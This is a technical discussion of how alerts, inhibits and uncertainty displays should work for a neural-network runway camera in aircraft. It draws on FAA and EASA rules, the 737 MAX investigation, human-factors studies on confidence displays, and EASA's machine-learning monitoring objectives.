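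Under the FAA's guidance, designers should also look for a single cause that could disable both a function and its alert. The runway network is vulnerable to this because the same image can lead it to produce a wrong position estimate with high confidence. An alert based only on the network's confidence would then fail too. Where a position error could be serious, designers should also use a trigger from outside the network, such as a comparison with another instrument.

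### Probability and urgency

An alert's level depends on what the crew has to do, so it can't be set from the model's probability alone. Suppose the system issued an advisory when the probability of a wrong position reached 20%, a caution at 50% and a warning at 90%. In cruise, with only cloud in the picture, any runway position from the network would almost certainly be wrong, so the crew would get a warning about a function they weren't using. At 100 feet, with the autopilot following the camera, a 10% chance of a dangerous error would produce no alert, although the pilots should act at once.

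The probability should determine whether to alert, through an alert budget or a threshold based on the harm from false and missed alerts. The required response should determine the alert's level, because high uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean high urgency. Detect-and-avoid systems already do this, issuing a caution or a warning for the same predicted loss of well clear depending on how soon it is expected.

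Regulators have disagreed about how urgent a loss of guidance is. According to the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation differences in addressing Flight Crew Alerting 25.1322* (2021), EASA had required a warning for loss of guidance during an approach on some projects. The American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, which the team represents, later agreed in a joint policy published by EASA that a warning isn't mandatory. Pilots need to know immediately that they have lost guidance, but whether they must also act immediately depends on the aircraft's height, the weather and the type of failure. A warning would distract pilots who can already see the runway and no longer need the guidance. The policy doesn't cover automatic landings or loss of the autopilot.

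Conflicting information can be more urgent than missing information. EASA reviewed a design in which the airspeed, attitude or altitude indications could disagree during approach and landing. The applicant had classified the disagreement as a warning but designed the alert as a caution, so EASA found that the design didn't comply.

### An example for the runway camera

The table below applies these rules to the runway camera. It is a reasoned example, not a standard, and assumes that each flag has passed a persistence filter. In the first two rows, the aircraft is following an instrument landing system (ILS), which guides it along radio beams. Decision height, often 200 feet, is the height at which pilots must break off the approach unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights.

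| Situation | What the system does with the camera's position | What the crew gets |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence 3 nautical miles out, with ILS guidance | Stops using it | Status message, or an advisory if the planned landing requires the camera |
| Low confidence at decision height, with ILS guidance | Stops using it | Silence until after landing |
| Low confidence at decision height, with no other guidance and a pilot flying by hand | Removes it from the display | Caution |
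| Low confidence at decision height, with the autopilot following the camera and no other guidance | Stops using it and disconnects the autopilot | Warning |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) flag in cruise | Nothing, as the function is not in use | Silence |
| Loss of the camera function in cruise | Marks it as unavailable | Advisory |
| Loss of the camera function on approach | Stops using it | The same as for low confidence at that point |

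An aircraft flying at 140 knots, three nautical miles from the runway, will reach it in about 77 seconds. If the camera is lost, the ILS continues to guide the aircraft, so the crew has nothing to do and may not need an alert. An advisory makes sense if the loss changes the plan, for example because the crew may use a lower decision height only when both sources are working.

At decision height, the model's confidence could be the same and the ILS could still be working, but a message would do more harm because the pilots are now looking for the runway. If the camera is their only guidance, they need to know at once that it is unreliable. A caution fits the regulators' reasoning better than a warning in this case, though the choice is debatable. In thick fog the pilots would have to go around immediately, which fits the definition of a warning. But the system can't determine whether they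 can see the runway. If they can't, they must go around at this height anyway, and if they can, they may be able to land safely.

When the autopilot is following the camera, the pilots have to take control immediately, so the alert should be a warning. Automatic removal is also safe only if the pilots have time to recover. If the autopilot is lost below decision height, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* calls for a manual go-around to be safe from any point down to touchdown, without exceptional skill or alertness.

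A network trained only on approach images will normally raise an out-of-distribution flag in cruise, so the system should record the flag but not tell the crew. If the flag continues when the runway should be in view, the lens may be iced over, and an advisory early in the approach would give the crew time to choose other guidance. A camera that detects other aircraft, however, is in use during cruise, so the crew needs at least an advisory if the camera can no longer detect traffic.

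Designers can't avoid these rules by calling an alert something else, such as a status message. The Certification Management Team agreed in 2023 that any sign of an abnormal condition on the primary flight display, which shows attitude, speed and altitude, is part of the alerting function. A red "CAM" flag there would therefore have to meet the requirements for a warning. For aircraft already approved under an older interpretation, the joint policy normally applies to new indications but exempts changes that only alter the logic of an existing one, such as its filter delay.

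### Several alerts at once

The FAA normally gives time-critical warnings the highest priority, followed by other warnings, cautions and then advisories. Only one spoken message or tone should sound at a time. An alert that is already sounding should finish unless the delay would prevent a timely response to a more urgent one. An interrupted alert may repeat afterward if its condition is still present.

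Terrain warning systems have a more detailed order. EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode* numbers alerts by priority, and these are some of the lower ones:

| Priority | Alert | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | "Sink rate" | Caution |
| 18 | "Don't sink" | Caution |
| 19 | "Glideslope" | Caution |
| 20 | Windshear detected ahead | Caution |
| 21 | "Approaching minimums" | Advisory |
| 22 | "Bank angle" | Caution |
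| 23 | Windshear detected around the aircraft | Caution |

The order of spoken messages doesn't always follow the alert levels. The "approaching minimums" advisory comes before two cautions, perhaps because it is useful for only a few seconds. EASA lists traffic alerts separately from the numbered ones and classifies resolution advisories as warnings and traffic advisories as cautions. In typical installations, windshear and terrain warnings take precedence over resolution advisories.

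A caution about the runway camera would have to fit into this order. The aircraft would descend about 25 feet during a two-second spoken message, and a "sink rate" message might have to wait. The designer should therefore keep the caution short and let more urgent alerts interrupt it. Giving the camera its own tone would be a poor alternative because, according to FAA guidance, studies generally recommend fewer than ten distinct tones in a cockpit.

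### Inhibiting alerts by phase of flight

An inhibit prevents an alert from appearing during a particular phase of flight. The FAA recommends inhibits where an alert could create a hazard by distracting the crew, where it gives unnecessary information, or where one higher-level alert can replace several others. Inhibits can be automatic or manual. For example, pilots may manually inhibit a landing configuration alert when they intend to land with an unusual flap setting. The cockpit must then show that the inhibit is on.

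Changing a threshold can have a similar effect. Terrain warning systems normally alert when the predicted clearance from the ground is too small, but every landing reduces that clearance to zero. EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.010 Required Functions and Interfaces* therefore calls for a lower clearance threshold during the visual part of an approach, typically the last nautical mile, to minimise nuisance alerts.

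Some landing systems have an "alert height", below which they have enough redundancy to continue after a single failure. European guidance quoted in the joint policy allows designers to inhibit some failure alerts from that height down. Inhibiting alerts would be reasonable for a camera that is one of several sources, but a camera that provides the only guidance has no such redundancy.

The monitor should keep running while its alert is inhibited. If the camera lens ices over in cruise, for example, the system needs to raise the alert when the inhibit ends and the approach begins. The height used to switch inhibits on and off should come from an instrument other than the camera, such as a radio altimeter. Otherwise, a large error in the camera's position estimate could inhibit the alert that should report it. The FAA asks manufacturers to show through analysis and tests that delayed or inhibited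 alerts don't harm safety.

### When one fault sets off several alerts

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, examined two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. On each flight, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high relative to the oncoming air. The false reading activated MCAS, an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The false reading also triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column.

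Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator. The test reproduced the movement of the tail surface but not the faulty sensor, so the other alerts the sensor would have triggered didn't appear. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly, and it classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". On the two accident flights and an earlier flight of one of the aircraft, the pilots' responses differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. The crew on the earlier flight went through three checklists and landed safely.

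The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They asked it to:

- require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly to an uncommanded movement of the controls, and to improve designs, procedures or training where necessary;
- tell foreign regulators about the problem;
- develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and add them to the certification process;
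- develop standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which failure and action matter most, and then require such tools on large aeroplanes.

The FAA's 2024 safety assessment rule lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, and none are from 2019. The agency could still have acted on the 2019 recommendations in other ways.

A runway camera could cause a similar cluster of alerts. If the navigation system used a wrong position from the camera, the crew might get a terrain alert, a "glideslope" alert and a message that the camera and satellite positions disagreed. Engineers should feed misleading images into the complete system, let all the resulting alerts appear, and measure what pilots do. A simulator test that showed only the camera caution would leave out the other alerts, as Boeing's did.

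Designers can also combine alerts that share a cause into one umbrella message. For example, after an engine shutdown, the crew gets one message instead of separate ones for the generator, hydraulic pump and air supply. Similarly, if snow on the runway triggers the camera's OOD monitor, model-scope monitor and geometric check, the crew needs only one message that the camera is unreliable.

A collector message replaces related alerts that don't share a cause. It is especially useful when the combined failure needs a different procedure from the individual failures, as when an aircraft loses two hydraulic systems instead of one. If the crew loses both the camera and satellite navigation, a collector message could contain the instruction to break off the approach, while the separate messages would each contain the instruction to use the other source.

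An umbrella message helps only if it identifies the right cause. If the camera and satellite positions disagree and there is no third source, a message that identifies the camera as faulty could lead the crew to follow a faulty satellite position. The message should report the disagreement instead. But the disagreement alerts on the 737 MAX didn't direct pilots to the most urgent action. The camera message therefore needs a checklist with a clear next step, such as breaking off the approach if the crew can't confirm either position.

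### A "degraded confidence" state

Designers could add a "degraded" state between "available" and "failed", for when a camera's position estimate is still usable but less certain than normal. This has precedents in existing rules. The FAA requires an alert when a flight control system enters a mode that significantly degrades the aircraft's handling. European rules call for a caution or warning when a synthetic vision guidance system is "lost or degraded". These systems help pilots fly an approach using a computer-generated view.

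After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, the French accident investigation agency, BEA, found that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew to diagnose blocked airspeed probes quickly. It recommended that EASA study whether crews should get a dedicated warning when specific monitoring is triggered, to help them understand the situation.

The main objection is that crews already get too many messages. The NTSB cites 1996 FAA research that found secondary alerts on some aircraft could make it hard to identify the main failure. A degraded state would add a message before the camera fails, and often when it doesn't fail at all.

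Suppose that the camera's confidence falls into the degraded range on 50 of 1,000 approaches, and that the camera later becomes unusable on five of those 50. If the message appears ten miles out and each crew spends ten seconds preparing to use another source, the 45 unnecessary messages take up seven and a half minutes in total, and five crews are ready when the camera fails. At 500 feet, the same 45 messages would distract crews at a much worse time, and the other five crews would have little time to prepare. This favours showing an advisory early in the approach and inhibiting it closer to the ground.

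The message also needs to change what the crew does. Pilots may have to fly differently when their flight controls degrade. If a camera degrades, they might select another source or use a higher decision height. If they would do nothing differently, the system can give the camera less weight in its position estimate without telling them. When a message is justified, it should replace the messages from individual monitors.

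A degraded state based on the network's confidence may also fail to appear when it should, as Klushyn and colleagues' test of a foggy approach suggests. A crew used to "degraded" messages could then take the absence of one as evidence that the camera was working normally.

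## Showing uncertainty to pilots and controllers

Once a message about the runway camera is worth sending, the designer has to decide how much of the network's uncertainty to include. The reading times in this table are rough estimates for a trained operator.

| Format | Example for the runway camera | What the operator can do | Time to read | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs removed | The runway symbol disappears | Use whatever guidance is left | None | An empty display can look like a safe one |
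| Valid or invalid flag | "CAM INVALID" | Stop using the camera | About a second | A barely acceptable position looks as good as an excellent one |
| Graded levels | Amber for "check", red for "do not use" | Check first or act at once | One or two seconds | Operators may ignore the lower level |
| Number or trend | A bound on the position error, with an arrow if it is growing | Prepare to lose the camera | A few seconds | The number can be precise and wrong |
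| Region | A band around the predicted runway | See where the error could matter | Several seconds or more | The edge looks like a hard limit |

### Removing bad outputs and simple flags

Removing unreliable data already has a precedent in conventional displays. SKYbrary's *SE034* (2022) describes a safety measure for new aeroplanes, under which the cockpit should announce conflicting attitude, airspeed and altitude data and remove invalid or misleading data. Removing the data suits a camera that fails on an occasional image, because the crew has no action to take.

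Operators can't learn a tool's weaknesses if they never see its mistakes. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers work safely with tools that aren't completely dependable. The controllers know from daily use and from colleagues when to trust each tool and how to work around it. That knowledge could go out of date when engineers retrain a network, because the new version may fail in different situations.

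A flag distinguishes "no traffic" from "unable to detect traffic", but it doesn't show how close the system is to its limit. With an alert limit of 35 metres, the camera counts as valid whether the bound on its error is 5 metres or 34. That is acceptable if the crew would fly the same way either way, but not if an earlier warning would give them time to prepare another source.

### Likelihood alarms

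A likelihood alarm has several levels, each for a different probability that the hazard is real. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Their participants did a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitor alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. The researchers found that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to their mental load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarm didn't improve tracking but helped people judge the signals when tracking was difficult.

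*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarm systems with two, three and four states. In the experiment, 44 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system inspected 100 containers, 30 of them bad. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and no way to check the alarm. Each system raised 68 alerts, of which 43% were correct. The three-state system divided these into red alarms, which were correct 88% of the time, and yellow warnings, which were correct 29% of the time. The four-state system divided the warnings further into amber (50% correct) and yellow (18% correct).

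Students acted on all the red alarms in the graded systems, but on only 12 of the 52 yellow warnings in the three-state system and 1 of the 34 in the four-state system. The last two columns below are calculated from the response rates and the share of true alerts at each level.

| System | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs | Bad containers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 38 of 68 | About 22 | About 14 |
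| Three states | 28 of 68 | About 10 | About 12 |
| Four states | 29 of 68 | About 9 | About 10 |

The graded alarms significantly reduced needless repairs, but the differences in misses were not statistically significant. Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that the students may have treated the four states as two, responding to yellow as they did to green. In that case, a two-state alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well. An alarm that went off only for the red and amber cases would raise 34 alerts, about 23 of them true. Students who acted on every alert would make about 11 needless repairs and miss about 7 bad containers.

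Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a third level. In each of their two experiments, 12 student pilots did the tracking task described earlier with two versions of the alerting system. One version gave only a "conflict" alert. The other added an amber or spoken "traffic" alert for aircraft that would pass at about the three-mile limit. Pilots were no faster or more accurate overall with the extra level, and in the first experiment their tracking error was 7% higher. When tracking was difficult, the extra level also slowed their responses in the first experiment and reduced their accuracy in the second.

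The levels in that study carried little extra information, which may explain the result. In the first experiment, 78% of the single-level alerts were true, compared with 81% of the "conflict" alerts in the graded version. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%. In the chemical plant, by contrast, the red alarm in the graded systems was twice as reliable as the two-state alarm. An extra level is therefore worth adding only if its alerts are much more or less reliable than the others and call for a different response.

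For rare hazards, even the highest alert level might be right only one time in ten. This is another reason to name the levels after the required response, such as "check" or "go around", rather than using words like "probable".

### Live confidence in an icing aid

The best evidence for displaying a learned model's confidence comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), which tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other had continually updated information about its confidence.

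The pilots who were shown updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite recoveries.

The pilots were experienced and the task was realistic, so the result is more relevant to the cockpit than most alarm studies. But the comparison group also had the aid's advice, so the experiment shows only that showing live confidence works better than showing a single average. It didn't test a system that withholds doubtful advice. The pilots could also feel how the aircraft responded and correct a mistake, whereas a crew following a camera through fog has no such feedback until the runway appears.

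### Numbers and trends

Showing uncertainty as a number lets operators set their own threshold, which is useful when they have information the system lacks. But the runway network updates its uncertainty 30 times a second, too fast for anyone to read, so the display has to smooth and round the value, which adds delay. A trend arrow is easier to read and could help a crew ten miles out prepare another source, though the trend may reverse.

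People respond to displayed confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students viewed simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then displayed a coloured bar showing 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was present. The confidence was calibrated, so 75% of the images with a 75% bar contained a target.

With clear images, students reported a target in about 18 of 24 cases at 75% confidence and 8 of 24 at 25%. They also reported a target in 63% of the empty images at 75% confidence, compared with 36% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss treat this increase as a drawback of displaying confidence. Some of it was reasonable, because a target was more likely in those images. However, from these figures, students appear to have been right about 70% of the time at both 75% and 25% confidence. They would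 have been right 75% of the time if they had ignored the images and followed the confidence bar. People who combine a good confidence estimate with their own weak impression can make worse decisions than if they used the estimate alone.

The aid's reputation also changed how students used the number. With poor images and 75% confidence, students reported a target in 20.3 of 24 cases when the experimenters described the aid as advanced, and in 17.8 when they described it as obsolete.

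### Regions on a map or camera image

A region can show where a problem might occur as well as how probable it is. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*, built such a display at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. It predicts conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead in four steps:

1. The program simulates both flights many times with different winds, aircraft speeds and pilot reaction times.
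2. At points along the routes, it counts the share of simulations in which the aircraft's protected zones overlap.
3. It colours the zones red if this share is above 90%, orange from 40% to 90%, and green below 40%.
4. It draws one boundary around all the zones of each colour.

Ten people at DLR, two of whom had controller qualifications, tried the display. They gave the maps an average of 8.9 out of 10 for conveying conflict information. But the conflict areas took more than 10 seconds to update, and six of the ten gave the display's speed only 3 to 5 points.

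The colours are a weakness. A 39% chance of losing separation appears in green, which many operators would read as safe, although a conflict could be serious enough to justify acting at a far lower probability. Nöhren and colleagues describe the thresholds as assumptions that users can adjust. The single boundary can also enclose airspace where the program found no conflict.

High ratings don't show that a display improves decisions. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* compared two displays based on the same air traffic control problem. Participants preferred one, but their actions varied more when they used it. They responded faster and gave fewer commands with the other display, particularly in light traffic, but they also left smaller safety margins.

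If the uncertainty were drawn as a region on the runway camera's image, a dangerous uncertainty would appear as a thin band around the runway, because an error of two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres along the approach path. A side view of the approach, marked in metres, would show the uncertainty much better.

Detect-and-avoid displays for remote pilots already use regions, in the form of coloured bands, which can widen when a track is uncertain. The pilot can't tell from a wide band alone whether the traffic is close or the track is poor. The distinction matters if better data may arrive before the pilot has to turn.

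### When displayed confidence does harm

Operators with no confidence display may be cautious in fog, but a display that overstates confidence can remove that caution. In the earlier invented example, 162 of 1,000 foggy images had errors, and 116 of those errors had scores of 0.9 or higher. If each image came from a different approach, a crew that compared the camera with a reliable second source every time would catch all 162 errors, but would catch only 46 if it skipped the check whenever the display read 90% or more.

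Experimental evidence suggests that wrong information can be worse than none. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter et al. had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display showing what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with commands and unfamiliar icing conditions. The study varied the aid's accuracy, not its stated confidence, but an overconfident display would encourage pilots to follow the same kind of inaccurate information.

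Colours can also influence pilots too much. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested displays that marked possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red. Some pilots found the red marks for slightly wet runways hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways fine.

### Percentages about rare events

Even a calibrated percentage is easy to misread. A 3% chance of a dangerous position error looks reassuring when it is displayed as "97% confidence". If one approach in 10,000 normally has such an error, 3% is 300 times the usual risk, and in the earlier example it was high enough to justify a missed approach.

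Crews can also misread what a percentage measures. Suppose the geometric check finds a mismatch so large that only 0.1% of good images would produce it. If a designer displays this as "99.9% abnormal", the crew might take it as a 99.9% chance that the position is wrong. If only one image in 10,000 has a dangerous error, the actual chance is about 9%, as in the earlier example of worn runway markings.

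Experience won't correct these mistakes quickly. The students in Spain and Bliss's experiment learned whether they were right after each of 192 trials, but a pilot who saw a warning of a 3% chance of error once a month would wait nearly three years, on average, for a real error. A display in operational units, such as "Error up to 60 m, limit 35 m", avoids some of the difficulty because it leads directly to a decision, although the 60 m figure still depends on a calibrated model.

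### Transparency or silence

Supporters of transparency argue that operators need to see a system's uncertainty to decide when to rely on it. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared two versions of a pilot advisory system. The more transparent version didn't necessarily increase pilots' trust, but it helped them judge whether their trust was appropriate.

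Borst and Hilburn (2023) describe MAHALO, a European project in which 35 working controllers in two countries tested machine-learning advice on traffic conflicts. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the controllers were open to using the system but less willing to base decisions on its outputs without inspecting them first.

The argument against showing uncertainty is that operators may have no time to assess a model. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) talked to professional pilots about two prototypes for choosing a diversion airport. The pilots wanted a guarantee beforehand that the system was trustworthy, and refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust it. They seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints about each airport to a ranked list of suggestions. These findings are preliminary.

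More explanation can also hinder users. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), part of another European project, ARTIMATION, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays of an algorithm's solution to a traffic conflict. One showed only the solution, one added a heat map of safe and conflicting routes, and one explained the solution as a sequence of pictures. All 11 experts and 6 of the 10 students preferred the plain solution, mainly because it was quicker to use. Participants warned that the heat map could hide information on the radar screen. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the displays. Participants thought the explanations would be more useful in planning and training.

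The large difference in available time partly explains why these results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to combine the two approaches. They divided 32 professional pilots equally among four versions of a diversion display: one with no AI support, one with recommendations in an emergency, one with continuous hints from normal flight onwards, and one with both.

In an urgent medical emergency, pilots given both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those given recommendations alone, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). Many had already prepared a plan, and the recommendation confirmed it. In another scenario, the system recommended Hanover without accounting for heavy traffic there. Six of the eight pilots given recommendations alone chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with three given both, four given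 hints alone and one with no AI. The groups were small, and only the difference between recommendations alone and no AI was statistically significant.

For the runway camera, this favours giving reasons and trends early in the approach, when the crew can compare sources and prepare an alternative. Near the ground, the system should discard bad position estimates and, if the crew has to act, give one clear instruction. Sarter et al. prefer status displays to commands unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This is a serious objection to commands when pilots have time to diagnose the problem, but a weaker one at 100 feet, where a crew that needs five seconds to respond has only about three left to interpret a status display.

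A controller looking at a conflict 15 minutes away has time to use an uncertainty region or compare several solutions, while one handling a conflict two minutes away may need only the aircraft involved and a proposed instruction. Even with plenty of time, an operator can't correct a wrong confidence score without other evidence about the hazard.

Further European trials may clarify which kinds of help work. DLR (2025) reports that the JARVIS project tested a cockpit assistant with 21 commercial pilots in autumn 2025, measuring its effects on workload and situational awareness. In the project's air traffic control trials, eight controllers compared conflict detection alone with two kinds of added advice, one learned from controllers' past decisions and one based on expert judgement. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reported that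 it was too early for results. The controller trials compare sources of advice, so they would not settle whether controllers should also see how uncertain the advice is.

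## What aviation regulators and standards bodies ask of uncertainty monitors

EASA's main guidance on uncertainty monitors is its concept paper on machine learning, whose Issue 2 dates from March 2024. It consists largely of numbered objectives for applicants, the companies seeking approval for a system. EASA can apply parts of the paper to individual projects and is basing new rules on it, though the paper itself isn't law.

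### Learning assurance and the design domain

The concept paper draws on two studies that EASA carried out with Daedalean, the Swiss company behind Balduzzi and colleagues' camera landing system. The first, in 2020, led to the first proposed guidelines for machine learning in aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. The study introduced a framework called learning assurance. Engineers can trace conventional code back to requirements but can't do this with a network's weights, so learning assurance also covers the data, the training and the tests of the trained network.

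EASA suggests out-of-distribution detectors for images because the limits of image inputs are hard to monitor directly, and it cites the 2020 study for these detectors. It cites the 2021 study for ways to explain a network's outputs, such as maps of the pixels that most influenced an answer.

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), by researchers at DLR, describes three definitions as central to learning assurance. Monitoring depends on all three: the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system; the operational domain (OD), which covers the conditions for the whole system; and the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the narrower conditions for the network.

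A later DLR paper, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), argues that existing software standards are insufficient for systems developed from data. The operational design domain (ODD) needs precise definitions because a monitor can only check limits it can measure. Engineers cannot program a monitor to check for "good visibility", and even if the ODD specifies at least 5 kilometres, they still need a way to measure visibility along the approach.

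### EASA's objectives for monitoring

These are the concept paper's main objectives for monitors. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not EASA's.

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Example for the runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| SA-01 | A safety assessment that covers the effects of machine learning | An analysis of what happens if snow hides the markings |
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | The standard deviations of the corner positions |
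| EXP-05 | Monitoring of whether inputs stay inside the ODD, in range and distribution | Limits on approach angle and an out-of-distribution detector |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of whether outputs stay within performance limits | The geometric check on the corners |
| EXP-07 | Monitoring of whether confidence stays at the specified level | A limit on the predicted position error |
| EXP-08 | Recording of what these monitors report | A log of all flags, including those the crew never sees |
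| EXP-18 | Training and procedures for handling the monitors' outputs | A checklist for an unreliable camera |
| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions, in time for the user to act | A caution during the approach |
| SRM-02 | Extra protection if too much risk remains | An automatic switch to conventional guidance |

Objective EXP-05 covers both range and distribution because inputs can shift without leaving the permitted range. Suppose a network makes dangerous errors on 0.1% of daytime approaches and 1% of approaches at dusk. A test with 5% of its approaches at dusk would give an error rate of about 0.15%. An airline that flies 60% of its approaches at dusk would have an error rate of 0.64%, even though every image is inside the ODD. A monitor that checks one image at a time can't detect this change. EASA therefore also asks applicants to record data in service and check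 whether their assumptions about the ODD still hold (SA-02 and SA-03).

EXP-04 allows an applicant to base confidence on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty, and it doesn't mention calibration. A network that reported 99% confidence in fog would still provide "an indication". But an applicant setting a meaningful limit under EXP-07 would have to show that the confidence was calibrated in each condition.

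EASA also distinguishes between data noise and model uncertainty, which it calls aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. It wants applicants to minimise data noise and allow for any that remains in the safety assessment. Learning assurance deals with model uncertainty, for example through better training data. This works for gaps that engineers find during development, but monitors have to catch the errors that undiscovered gaps cause in service.

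### From a monitor's flag to a crew alert

The operational design domain (ODD) and the operational domain provide a partial rule for when to alert the crew. If an input is outside the ODD but inside the operational domain, EASA expects the system to keep performing its task by other means. If the input is outside the operational domain, the system can't perform its task, and EASA expects an alerting function and a procedure for the crew.

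Suppose the runway camera's operational domain is daylight, but the network's operational design domain (ODD) excludes a low sun straight ahead. In that case, the system could switch to satellite data when the sun is low and straight ahead, and the crew might not need an alert. At night, the crew would need to know that the function was unavailable.

The rule doesn't specify what to do when the network has low confidence inside both domains. EXP-19 calls for timely information about unsafe conditions, but doesn't specify whether it should be a warning, a caution or an advisory, or how long a flag must last before the crew is alerted. The designer has to work this out from the existing alerting rules and the response the crew needs to make. EASA doesn't require the display to show a confidence number, but the system should compute one and include it in explanations "as needed".

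Under EASA's objective HF-31, a system that fails should diagnose the problem and present the relevant information to the user. EASA suggests doing this partly by telling users what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. But even the engineers may not know why a network misplaced a runway corner, and a crew at 100 feet has no time to read an explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA recommends concise explanations when time is short.

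The amount of explanation EASA expects also depends on who makes the decision. It would class a runway camera that only displays a position as Level 1A, for which it considers existing cockpit design rules sufficient. If the system recommended a go-around, it would be Level 1B, and the crew would need explanations to judge the advice. If it continued or broke off the landing automatically and the pilot could override it, it would be Level 2A. EASA expects objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 to be relevant at all levels, with the demands depending mainly on how critical the function is.

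### Evidence that a monitor works

Aviation safety assessments normally treat only hardware as failing at random. For software, engineers follow a strict development process to keep errors out and don't calculate a failure probability. A neural network can be wrong on some inputs even if its developers followed the process perfectly. When a numerical assessment is necessary, EASA therefore wants performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure will occur. It acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult.

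One approach that EASA describes starts with the error on the data available during development, $E_{\text{in}}$, and adds a margin for how much worse the network could be on new data:

$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{in}} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

If the network makes dangerous errors on 0.10% of the development approaches, and the rate in operation is at most 0.05 percentage points higher, the safety assessment should assume 0.15%. EASA cautions that these rates are averages, so the error rate in snow could be far higher.

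If the network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of these errors, an undetected error occurs on one approach in 100,000. But a tenth of the errors might have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as a snowbank that looks exactly like a runway edge. The monitor would then miss all of these and 1% of the others, so an undetected error would occur on about one approach in 9,000.

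An applicant needs evidence that the monitor is independent of the network it checks. When designers duplicate a function for reliability, EASA asks them to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. It adds that extra protection may have to be independent of the learned component. By that standard, an ensemble trained on the same images would be a weak monitor, and even the geometric check is not fully independent, because it relies on the network's own standard deviations. The most direct test is to collect cases in which the network is dangerously wrong and count how many the monitor misses.

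To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of errors, engineers must test it on about 300 separate errors and see it catch every one. If one error occurs per 1,000 approaches, collecting that many in ordinary flying would take about 300,000 approaches, so most would have to come from simulation or deliberate searches for difficult conditions. The mix of conditions also matters, because if only three of the 300 errors occurred in snow, the monitor could miss as many as 63% of errors in snow and still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

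By the same calculation, showing that a monitor meets the windshear limit of one nuisance warning per 3,000 flights would take about 9,000 flights with no nuisance warnings. These flights should be separate from the ones engineers used to choose the thresholds.

A company has to meet EASA's objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording again if it uses an approved network at a new airport, gives it a new function or runs it on a different computer. An out-of-distribution detector with thresholds that suit one airport's asphalt could flag every image at another.

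Once the system is in service, recordings should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation, and the inputs and outputs that led up to it. They should also show long-term trends. They could help identify a local problem like the windshear alerts at Kansai.

### Limits on error rates and critical functions

None of the objectives in the table sets a maximum for missed errors, unnecessary alerts, lost availability or delay. Under SA-03, applicants define the metrics, target values and thresholds for monitoring in service. This flexibility makes sense because more missed errors are acceptable in a camera that backs up a radio beam than in one that provides the only guidance. However, applicants may propose limits their systems already meet. Two approved cameras could then alert at very different rates, and pilots who moved between aircraft would not know how far to trust either. The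 windshear standard avoids this by setting common limits for all manufacturers.

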